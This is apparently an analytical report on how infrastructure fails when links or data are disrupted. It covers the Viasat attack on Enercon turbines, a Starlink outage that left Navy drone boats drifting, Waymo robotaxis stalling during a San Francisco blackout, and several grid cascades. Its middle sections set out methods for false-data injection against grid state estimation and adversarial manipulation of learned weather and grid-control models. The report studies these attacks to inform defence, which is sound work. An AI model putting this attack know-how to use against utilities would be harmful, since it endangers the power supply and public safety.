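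A turbine can run this way because its controller measures the wind and the grid's frequency locally. Shutting down whenever the service link failed would have been the worst fallback for the grid, although it sounds the safest. If Enercon had programmed its turbines that way, the attack could have become a problem for the power grid. At a third of their capacity, the turbines would have been supplying about 3.7 gigawatts, and continental Europe's grid keeps fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The modems failed over 45 minutes, so slower power stations could probably have made up much of the difference.

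Recovery took much longer than the attack. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 677 wind farms had been reconnected and 618 were still cut off on 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected 1,217 wind farms and more than 95% of the turbines. Technicians had to replace modems on site or install a mobile phone connection. Many wind farms had no backup link, and Enercon began preparing a mobile phone backup to sell to its customers.

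DW's *War in Ukraine highlights vulnerability of critical energy infrastructure* reported that the turbines could not be reset remotely during those weeks. If, for illustration, one turbine in 200 stopped each day with a minor fault that staff would normally clear remotely, 5,800 turbines would need 29 site visits a day. If technicians could manage only 20, the number of idle turbines would grow by nine a day and reach 234 after 26 days. Running without a link is therefore a good fallback for a few days, but it gets worse as small faults accumulate.

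### Boats left drifting

*Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, describes a Navy test off the California coast with boats that depended on Starlink, SpaceX's network of nearly 10,000 satellites. When the whole network failed, the test stopped for almost an hour, leaving about two dozen boats bobbing in the water. Reuters relied on internal Navy documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and neither the Navy nor SpaceX commented.

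Reuters does not give the exact day of the outage, but it was probably 18 August 2025, when it-daily (2025) reported a global outage with more than 30,000 complaints in the United States alone. A failure in SpaceX's own software caused an earlier outage on 24 July, which lasted more than two hours and is described in Engadget's *Starlink outage*. A network of thousands of satellites can keep working after losing a few of them, but a software failure can disrupt the whole network because the satellites share the software that runs it.

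The boats also had trouble when Starlink was working. In tests in April 2025, the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once strained the connection. In its report on those tests, the Navy also blamed radios and network equipment from two other suppliers, so switching satellite companies might not have solved the problem.

There is no sign that the drifting boats harmed anyone. A boat drifting at one knot moves one nautical mile in an hour, which matters far more in a busy shipping lane than on a test range. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That judgement is easier to accept for boats that can continue a mission on their own than for boats that stop whenever they lose contact.

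### Why Waymo's cars waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

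Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

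Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service. It said that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began recalling some cars because the power cut had also reached its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

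Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned about cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's cars rely heavily on machine learning, but in this case they were waiting for a person. In its account to the CPUC, Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests and did not mention lost connections. If that is right, the link mostly worked, but there were too few people to answer. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune that the failure was in how the operation was managed, not in the cars' software.

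### How a queue of requests grows

A small increase in demand can cause long waits if it pushes total demand above what the staff can handle. The following figures are illustrative because Waymo has not published its own.

Suppose 40 staff each clear one request a minute, so together they clear 40. On a normal evening the cars send 30 requests a minute, and almost nobody waits. A power cut then doubles demand to 60 a minute. The queue grows by

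60 − 40 = 20 requests a minute

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. A new request joins the back of the queue, and staff need

600 / 40 = 15 minutes

to reach it. The trouble does not end when the lights come back on. With demand back at 30 a minute, staff have only enough spare time to clear ten old requests a minute, so the queue takes another hour to disappear.

| Requests a minute during the power cut | Queue after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
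|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | Almost none | None |
| 45 | 150 | Nearly 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 90 | 1,500 | 37.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |

A real fleet would partly limit the queue, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose 900 cars each send a request every 15 minutes while driving. At first they send 60 requests a minute. Once 300 cars are waiting, the other 600 send only 40 a minute, which is as many as the staff can clear. The queue stops growing, and each car waits seven and a half minutes. By then a third of the fleet is standing still, and the stopped cars may hold up others and cause more requests.

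Acting early also keeps the queue shorter. If the company in the first example reduced demand after five minutes, 100 requests would be waiting. If it took 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge began, there would be 1,100.

Waymo has made two changes that address this. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. In the illustration, cutting requests by a third would stop the queue from growing. With fewer requests, however, cars will cross some intersections without a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. Cars that had already lost their connection would also not receive the message that marks the area.

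### How much the stopped cars got in the way

Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the reporting rules class as needing outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its account of a public hearing, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

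There were fewer than about 23 stops at dark signals for every 100 successful crossings. That upper limit counts all stops, including those caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Neither this rate nor the 96% figure measures how long the cars waited, so a car that held up traffic for half an hour and then drove on counts as one of the 96%.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, documents 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven were about Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of the blocked transit vehicles waited 41 minutes. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which is consistent with a queue that took time to clear.

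Fire department records include three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- **Substation fire:** A Waymo car blocked traffic at the fire that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more fire engines.
- **Ambulance:** A stopped car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
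- **Second fire:** A car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The city had sent companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 pm, and at 5:53 a dispatcher who had called about the car was still on hold.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already busy because emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average. The stopped cars therefore took up dispatchers' time even where they didn't block an emergency vehicle.

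San Francisco's agencies acknowledge that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that most emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. They also say their records leave out many incidents because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents. None of the records shows that a delay caused an injury or death.

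### Why stopping can be harmful for a fleet

Hobbs and her colleagues' work on runtime assurance concerns the safety of a single system and treats stopping as a car's safe state. Stopping makes a collision less likely, and other drivers can go around one stationary car. The effect on the city depends on how many cars stop, where, and for how long.

If a shared cause stops 80 cars of an 800-car fleet in traffic lanes at once, an ambulance that turns around to avoid one may meet another. In San Francisco, the shared cause stopped cars at intersections on a day when the fire department had 58% more calls than usual.

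This is a common-mode failure because the cars had the same software, followed the same rule about confirmation and depended on the same remote staff. The fleet could block the streets even if every car behaved as its designers intended.

Many of Baidu's cars in Wuhan also stopped together, but there seems to be no equally detailed public technical account of why. A lost connection, a failed central computer (see the section on whether automation turns small faults into wide outages) or a faulty software update could each stop 100 cars at once, and each would need a different remedy. More remote staff might have prevented much of the trouble in San Francisco, for example, but would not help a car that could not receive their answers.

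A fleet therefore needs limits of its own, in addition to those that protect each car. The monitor on a water tank has to start closing the valve before the water reaches the limit, and a company likewise has to act before its queue of requests gets too long. If the longest acceptable wait is five minutes, the queue for the 40 staff in the illustration can reach 200. If it takes ten minutes to get enough cars off the road, and the queue grows by 20 a minute, it will grow by 200 in that time. The company would have to start removing cars as soon as the queue began to form.

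A company can also choose a better place for its cars to stop. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in groups. A parked car does much less harm than one stopped in the middle of an intersection. But if the car needs an instruction from headquarters to park, this fallback also depends on the link. Onboard software could instead send the car to the kerb after two minutes without an answer, if there was space and it could get there safely.

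### Which failures spread to other infrastructure

Only the San Francisco case clearly meets the definition of a cascade across several kinds of infrastructure. A fire in the power grid turned off the traffic lights, which led to more requests than Waymo's staff could answer. The resulting queue left cars in the road, and some blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance. Removing any one of these steps would have prevented or reduced the obstruction.

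| | Viasat | Starlink | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on modems | Failure of the whole network | Power cut, then too many requests for remote staff |
| Fallback state | Turbines kept generating | Boats drifted | Some cars waited in the road |
| Effect on others | Turbine owners lost remote service; other customers lost broadband | Navy test stopped | Delays to traffic, public transport and emergency services |
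| Recovery | More than 95% of turbines reconnected after nearly eight weeks | Almost an hour | Most service resumed the next day |

The cascade stayed within one city and lasted for hours. It may have come close to affecting the power grid in turn, because one of the stopped cars was in the way of firefighters at the burning substation. But the first fire engine had arrived within two minutes of the call, and the city does not say that the car prolonged the power cut. The incident happened about two and a half hours before Waymo's surge in requests, so the resulting queue could not have caused it.

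The attack on Viasat affected many more organisations, but mostly by disabling their modems directly. The failure spread from broadband to the energy sector when Enercon's turbines lost their service link, but it went no further because neither the turbines nor the grid operators needed that link to keep electricity flowing. The Starlink outage stopped the Navy's test but had no reported effect on other kinds of infrastructure.

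How long a link takes to recover is a poor guide to the harm caused by its failure. The turbines kept supplying electricity during the nearly eight weeks they took to reconnect, while a car that blocked the road for 40 minutes could delay an ambulance for just as long. Losing a link matters most when the equipment cannot decide what to do next without it and occupies space that other people need.

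### What California has required since

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in the current review of its rules. San Francisco's agencies disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, with joint exercises to test them. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in autonomous vehicles, also favour extra permit conditions for large fleets. Koopman called the blackout a warning and said an earthquake would have been worse.

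During an earlier emergency in San Francisco, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response, according to the city. At the public hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and said it had given its emergency line staff more training. It declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the same queue could form again.

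California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the parts on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that local officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The DMV can now also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, and companies must report cars that become immobilised.

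The 30-second rule would have ended the long waits on hold. It might have helped less with the delayed ambulance, because a car can stay where it is after someone answers the call. The two-minute rule more closely addresses the problem at the second fire, where the city had sent out warnings, but a company can comply by sending an instruction that a stranded car cannot follow.

The CPUC has been less active on this point. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's plan to expand into more of California. San Diego's transport agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection because road safety is the DMV's responsibility. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026)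 proposes further rules on exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stoppages or emergency plans. The commission could vote on it no earlier than 8 October 2026.

SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, would give a company five minutes to move a car that is blocking the road but can still drive. If the car needs towing or a visit from staff, the company would have 30 minutes, so an ambulance stuck behind the car could still lose half an hour.

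## Whether false measurements can mislead the models that infrastructure relies on

False measurements can be harder to notice than a lost link. Power companies have always had faulty meters, so their software compares readings and discards those that do not fit. People disagree about how well these checks would work against an attacker who understands them, and about whether learned models are easier to mislead than conventional ones.

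### How a control centre checks its meters

State estimation, the control centre's calculation of the grid's condition, depends on having more meters than necessary. Suppose one power line feeds two branches, and meters show 100 megawatts on the line, 60 on the first branch and 40 on the second. Any two readings determine the third, so the extra meter serves as a check.

If the first meter goes wrong and reports 70, the branches add up to 110 while the line still shows 100. The software then looks for the flows that come closest to all three readings, by making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. The best fit is about 66.7 and 36.7 megawatts, for a total of 103.3. Each reading misses its estimate by 3.3 megawatts, and the squared differences add up to

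3.33² + 3.33² + 3.33² ≈ 33.3

If each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, chance pushes this sum above 6.6 only once in a hundred checks, so a sum of 33.3 triggers an alarm. With only three meters, the software cannot identify the wrong reading, because all three differ from its estimates by the same amount. A real grid has many spare meters, so the software can remove the most suspicious reading and recalculate until the remaining readings agree.

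The check fails when false readings agree with one another:

| First branch | Second branch | Line | Mismatch | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 100 | None | No, and all the readings are true |
| 70 | 40 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 70 | 40 | 110 | None | No, although two readings are false |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | None | No, although two readings are false |

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this weakness is general. Engineers often describe a grid with a simplified equation,

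z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown condition of the grid and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that follows from the grid's layout and gives the reading each meter should show for any condition. The software calculates the best estimate, x̂, and raises an alarm if z is too far from Hx̂.

This distance shows only whether some possible condition of the grid would produce the readings. False readings that fit a possible but not actual condition give a distance no larger than true readings would, so no check based on the distance can detect them.

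In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated grids of up to 300 nodes. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen quantity to a chosen wrong value by falsifying data from ten meters. The false readings do not have to fit perfectly, because the alarm must tolerate ordinary errors. In the three-meter example, it would not go off for a mismatch of up to about 4.5 megawatts.

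### What protects the estimate

One remedy is a meter that an attacker cannot reach. A protected second meter on the line would still read 100, contradict the false 110 and set off the alarm. It would not expose the false readings in the last row of the table, which only move 10 megawatts from one branch to the other. Protecting the meters on both branches would expose any false flow, because those two readings determine everything else. Likewise, consistent false data cannot go undetected in a large grid if the protected meters alone are enough to calculate the grid's condition.

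*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) cites a proposal to protect the most influential meters, for example with encryption. Encryption helps protect a reading on its way to the control centre, but it does not protect against tampering with the meter itself.

As with the water tank, range checks based on physical limits catch only cruder falsified readings, such as 110 megawatts on a line whose equipment cannot carry more than 105.

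An attacker would also need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Companies normally keep this information inside their control centres. The attacker would then have to alter several meters, many of them in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties, and add that their simplified equation becomes less accurate for large grids and that experienced staff might notice something odd. But they also cite later research that used the full equations and required less knowledge of the grid.

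A false estimate does harm only if it leads to a bad decision. Suppose the first branch can safely carry 65 megawatts. A false estimate of 70 might make staff reroute power unnecessarily, which wastes money. An estimate of 60 when the true flow is 70 would be more dangerous, because the branch could overheat unnoticed. The branch's protective relay would still measure the current locally and disconnect the branch if the overload became severe.

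### False storms in a learned weather model

Weather services also check observations against one another, but the atmosphere has no simple total that the readings must match. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested how far slightly falsified observations could shift the forecasts of GenCast, a Google machine-learning model they considered the best of its kind.

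GenCast starts from two descriptions of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and a field of random noise. It removes the noise in 40 steps to produce a description of the weather 12 hours later, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead. In the tests, each description covered 65,160 grid points and contained more than five million values.

The researchers picked 100 towns and cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous and chose a date in 2022 for each. They altered the weather data from two days before that date to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there.

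In the experiments, the researchers made tiny changes to measurements all over the globe. The paper's abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which suggests a few forged readings among many genuine ones, but the percentage is the resulting increase in the data's normal noise. The researchers capped this increase at 0.25%. They reasoned that one satellite would typically have more influence than that, because about 100 satellites supply the main European forecasting centre.

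| False forecast | Noise increase needed for an extreme | Chance of detection at that level | Average effect at the 0.25% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | 3.1% | 30.7 metres per second faster |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 3.0% | 24.6°C hotter |
| Rain | Below 0.05% | 0.2% | 221 mm more in 12 hours |

The detection figures come from a statistical test that uses the exact normal noise level, which no real weather service knows. Imgrund and colleagues also made GenCast's forecasts miss real events. They moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans and removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the target area in South Asia. When they hid the European heatwave of 2006, the forecast temperature around the North Sea fell to between 5°C and 10°C, which a human forecaster would surely have questioned in midsummer.

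These results assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can alter the finished grid of weather data. The first assumption is realistic for GenCast and several other models because their developers have published them. The second is less realistic because someone who controlled a satellite could change only its raw observations, which the weather service would then combine with data from many other sources. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their low noise limit allows for this, but they did not run false observations through that process. An attacker would also have to keep up the deception, since weather services issue new forecasts at least twice a day.

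The study did not include an attack on a conventional model, so it cannot show that learned models are easier to mislead. Conventional models also magnify small errors in their starting data, which is why weather services run each forecast many times from slightly different starting points.

For a power grid, a forecast that omits a real storm could be worse than one that predicts a false storm. Large wind turbines typically shut down when the wind reaches about 25 metres per second. If a forecast wrongly predicted a storm, a grid operator might pay for 1,000 megawatts of unneeded generation from other sources. If it omitted a real storm, the operator might count on 1,000 megawatts of wind power and get none. Later forecasts and the wind farms' own instruments would probably reveal the storm some hours ahead, leaving time to start other power stations.

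Imgrund and colleagues considered checking extreme forecasts against a conventional model. This would miss a storm hidden by false measurements, because a forecast of calm weather would not trigger the check. Running both models all the time would reveal that they disagreed but not which one was wrong. The researchers recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models until every data source is trustworthy. That seems too strict for a grid operator, who could respond to disagreement between the forecasts by keeping more generating capacity in reserve.

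### Forecasts with missing satellites

Researchers can test the loss of satellite data by running a model without one instrument's data, which is easier than testing the effect of falsified data. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes such tests on a machine-learning system that estimates the current weather from satellite observations. For each instrument, the developers measured how much the estimate's error changed when that instrument's data was missing.

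One version of the model was trained only on real observations, and another on both real and simulated observations. The second version lost much more accuracy without two microwave instruments, which measure temperature and humidity, or without GNSS radio occultation. In radio occultation, a receiver in orbit measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. A failure of satellite navigation could therefore also remove some of the data behind a weather forecast.

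The second version can lose more accuracy than the first when an instrument is missing and still be the more accurate of the two. Suppose the first version has an average error of 1°C, which grows by 5% without the instrument, and the second has an average error of 0.9°C, which grows by 10%. Without the instrument, their errors are 1.05°C and 0.99°C.

These experiments measured errors in the estimate of current weather, not in the forecast that a grid operator would use. They compared two learned versions, so they do not show whether a conventional system would be less affected by the same loss.

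### Learned grid controllers with corrupted readings

A learned controller acts directly on its inputs, so false readings can do harm sooner than they would through a forecast. Tjhay and colleagues tested one on a simulated grid of 14 nodes. Every five minutes, the controller could change how the lines connected to relieve overloads. The researchers altered the readings it received but left the grid unchanged.

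The tests used random errors, such as a missing measurement, and small changes calculated to make the controller's best action look worse. They also used an adversary, a second program trained to find which readings to alter, and when, to do the most damage. Performance in the table combines how long the grid kept running and the controller's total score.

| Type of corruption | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with accurate data |
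|---|---|---|
| New random error in 20% of steps | 6 | Above 90% |
| New random error in every step | 34 | Below 90% |
| Small calculated changes in every step | 2 | Above 90% |
| Trained adversary | 53 | Below 30% |

The adversary changed fewer than twice as many decisions as the most frequent random errors did, yet caused far more damage. A controller that copes well with faulty sensors may therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. Tjhay and colleagues limited the calculated changes to 10% of each reading because earlier research claimed that state estimation misses errors up to that size. But the adversary could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and a basic range check would probably reject many of those. Tjhay and colleagues envision an assistant that makes recommendations to staff, but the simulation included no staff who could reject bad ones.

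In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) looked at whether training could make a controller harder to mislead. Their learned controller adjusted batteries, solar inverters and other equipment once an hour on a simulated local network of 123 nodes. With accurate readings, voltages went outside the permitted 5% margin 650 times in 50 simulated days. When the researchers chose false voltage readings to do as much harm as possible, this happened 5,437 times.

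A new controller trained on the same kind of false readings kept every voltage within the limits in the same test. It also scored slightly better than the original controller when the readings were accurate. Another controller, trained on a simpler attack, had 257 violations under the stronger one. Training on false readings therefore helps, but how well it works may depend on whether engineers anticipate the right attack.

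Chung and Zhang assumed that the attacker had full access to the controller's inner workings, which would be hard to obtain in practice. They also let false readings be off by up to 10% of the normal voltage, twice the permitted margin. Many of these readings would look like voltage violations to staff, who might investigate even if they did not suspect an attack.

Neither study tested a conventional controller against the same attacks. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*. In a simplified simulation, they tested a fixed-rule controller and learned controllers, first with imperfect estimates of electricity demand and then with corrected ones. Both kinds performed better with the corrected estimates, so bad data is a problem for conventional control too. However, the errors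 were not malicious, and the study does not show which kind of controller an attacker could mislead more easily.

### Intruders in working controllers

Attackers are already trying to get the access that these studies assume, at least to conventional equipment such as programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two other American agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The agencies warn that intruders are using AI to write attack scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring software. The targets include energy and water companies.

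The attackers in this campaign use AI, but the controllers are ordinary automation. The agencies say the scripts can read and change a controller's memory and programs, and they believe the intruders are studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later.

The advisory reports no falsified measurements. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the hackers' activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

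This access would give an attacker part of what Liu and colleagues thought they needed. An intruder who can change a controller's memory may be able to alter a reading before it leaves the site, and one who can read the controller's program can learn how the plant works. But to corrupt a grid's state estimate without detection, the intruder would need to alter readings so that they agree with one another, often at several substations. The advisory does not describe anyone doing that.

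Small companies may be the easiest targets. John Watters, who runs the cybersecurity company iCounter, told SC Media that a small water utility may have one IT person responsible for everything from email to the controllers. Benny Czarny of OPSWAT, another cybersecurity company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson was to close off attackers' routes to critical equipment, whether or not the attackers use AI. iCounter and OPSWAT could both benefit from higher security spending, but the agencies' main recommendations also include disconnecting controllers from the internet.

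American agencies have confirmed false data in a separate campaign, which they attribute to a group linked to Iran. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026, updated 22 July), the FBI, CISA and five other government bodies reported that intruders had altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning. A few of the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

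The advisory mentions no learned model, but these attacks matter for proposals to let machine learning only advise human operators. A person who checks a model's advice against a screen has no independent check if an intruder controls both the screen and the model's inputs. A gauge on the equipment, or a monitor with its own protected sensor, would be more useful.

The attacks on state estimation, learned weather models and learned grid controllers described here all took place in simulations or on archived data. Investigators have confirmed false data on operators' screens in working infrastructure, but there seems to be no public report of false measurements causing a learned model to make a harmful decision. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that learned models are safe, because few operators let these models control equipment and an attack that uses consistent false data could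 go unnoticed.

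## Whether automation turns small faults into wide outages

Large outages often start with a minor fault, such as a tree touching a power line or an error in a file. Critics of automation say it spreads such faults faster than anyone can respond, while its defenders say it contains far more faults than it spreads. Official inquiries and company reports describe several major outages in enough detail to test these claims and to see whether machine learning or satellites played a part.

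### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the first official account, *Interim Report* (2003). The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its power lines.

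Two computer systems that should have warned staff were out of action that afternoon. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the main server failed. Everything on it, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the control room about the server failures, and for more than an hour the operators took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

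The second system was the state estimation software at MISO, the organisation that oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest. At about 12:15 it produced a result with too large an error, because it still listed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst corrected the entry, forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and went to lunch. A colleague noticed at about 14:40, but the software failed again because another line had tripped and its status had not reached MISO. Staff needed about 50 minutes to confirm which entry was wrong. The system was fully operational again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

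MISO's problem is the closest any of these outages came to a false sensor input. Its software correctly detected that the readings did not match its list of lines, but staff had no estimate until they found the error.

FirstEnergy's first major line tripped at 15:05, and two more followed after touching trees. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid able to survive losing another. FirstEnergy had an hour before a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, tripped under heavy load at 16:05:57. After that, nobody could have stopped the cascade.

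Conventional relays then spread it. A common type of relay calculates

apparent impedance = voltage / current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally means a fault, and the relay disconnects the line. Each relay also watches for faults well beyond its own line, in case the relay there does not work. Suppose this long-range setting trips the line when the impedance falls below 60% of normal. If heavy demand pulls the voltage down to 85% and pushes the current up to 170%, the impedance is

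0.85 / 1.7 = 50%

of normal, and the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. The power moves to other lines, where the same thing can happen. Many important lines tripped in this way, and within about seven minutes more than 508 generating units had shut down.

The disturbance weakened with distance, and the denser high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed it. The trips also helped stop the blackout from spreading, because once relays had cut every line between the Northeast and the rest of the eastern grid, no more power could surge across. Most of New England separated with roughly enough generation to meet its own demand and kept its supply.

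The overloads spread in a clear cascade, but it began with a shared cause, since poor tree-cutting took out three major lines. Neither satellites nor machine learning was involved. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force puts most of the blame on organisations. It found that FirstEnergy did not understand how weak its own system was and had no procedure for checking that its alarms worked.

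### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, disappeared from the grid within a minute and a half. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains what happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

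Most short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves, as when wind blows a branch off a wire, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and tries to reconnect it. This line was set for three attempts at each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another drop in voltage. The area had six drops in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

A data centre's batteries can easily cover a gap that short. But many of the sites also counted the drops, and after three within a minute they switched to backup power and stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The first three drops came at 0, 0.5 and 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

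All the equipment except the lightning protection worked as its owners intended. The line's reconnection settings and the data centres' counting rule each suited their own system, but together they removed as much demand as a large city uses. The counters would not have triggered if engineers had spaced the reconnection attempts so that no minute contained more than two voltage drops.

This was a common-mode failure, in which the data centres responded separately to the same drops in voltage and none pushed another off the grid. The sudden loss of demand raised both frequency and voltage. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal and came down after operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. NERC found that neither had reached a worrying level, although Data Center Dynamics reported that Virginia had "narrowly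 avoided power cuts".

The amount of load switching to backup power is growing, however. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told a committee of PJM, the regional grid operator, that data centres had moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup power that day after a single line fault in the same area. That is two and a half times the 2024 figure. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, against a limit of 30. The committee's chair complained that the data centres "are disconnecting too early".

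Site owners have a reason to disconnect early because switching to backup power costs them little, while a crash could cost a lot. This becomes a problem only when dozens of neighbouring sites do the same, just as 80 robotaxis stopped in the road cause an obstruction when one would only be a nuisance. Many of these sites run AI models, but the switching followed fixed rules.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

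The higher voltage in Virginia did not disconnect anything else, but higher voltage did cause further disconnections in Spain on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists swings in the grid, gaps in voltage control, differences in how power stations regulated voltage, and sudden disconnections of generators.

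These problems were dangerous together because generators have protection that disconnects them when voltage gets too high, and each disconnection can raise voltage further and trigger the next. Many power stations help to hold voltage down, and they stop doing so when they disconnect. The lines they were feeding also carry less power, and a lightly loaded line pushes voltage up.

Suppose four groups of generators disconnect at 110%, 111%, 112% and 113% of normal voltage, and each loss raises the voltage by one percentage point. When the voltage reaches 110%, the first group disconnects, which raises the voltage to 111% and disconnects the second, and so on until all four are lost. If each loss raised the voltage by only half a point, it would settle at 110.5% after the first group disconnected, and the other three would keep running. A modest improvement in voltage control can therefore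 prevent the loss of one group from spreading to the rest.

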